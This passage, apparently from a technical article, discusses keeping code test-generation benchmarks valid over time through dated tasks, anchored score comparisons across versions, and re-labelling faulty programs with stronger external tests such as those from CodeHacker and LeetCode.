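Adding new tasks regularly helps with both problems. TESTEVO-BENCH records the date of every code change, so a team can score a model using only changes made after its training data ends. Its developers plan to add tasks periodically and publish dated versions. The agents did markedly worse on the newest tasks, which could mean that their training data included some of the older ones or that the newer ones are harder.

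After the team adds programs to the panel, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless at least one saved generator is run on both versions. If that generator scores 60% on the old version and 50% on the new one, a later generator that scores 55% on the new version is 5 points better, even though its score is below 60%. The team therefore has to store old checkpoints and run them again.

The labels also need updating. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, which has its own private tests. LeetCode rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. A panel labelled with the weaker tests would leave out all the rejected programs, whose bugs are probably among the hardest to catch.

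Re-labelling means running stronger tests on the solutions that passed and adding those that fail to the panel of faulty programs. Human review is worth the expense for "faulty" programs that no valid test has caught, since some may be correct. If 5% of a panel is correct programs mislabelled as faulty, a perfect generator can score only 95%. Storing every checkpoint's tests lets the team recompute old scores without generating the tests again.

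The stronger tests should come from outside the training run. *CodeHacker*, by Shi, Yin and colleagues, describes an agent that writes targeted tests to expose wrong solutions that benchmarks accept. A dataset from He and colleagues has stricter tests for about 32,500 problems. If a team used its own generator instead, it would add only programs that the generator already catches, and the generator's score would rise without its tests improving.
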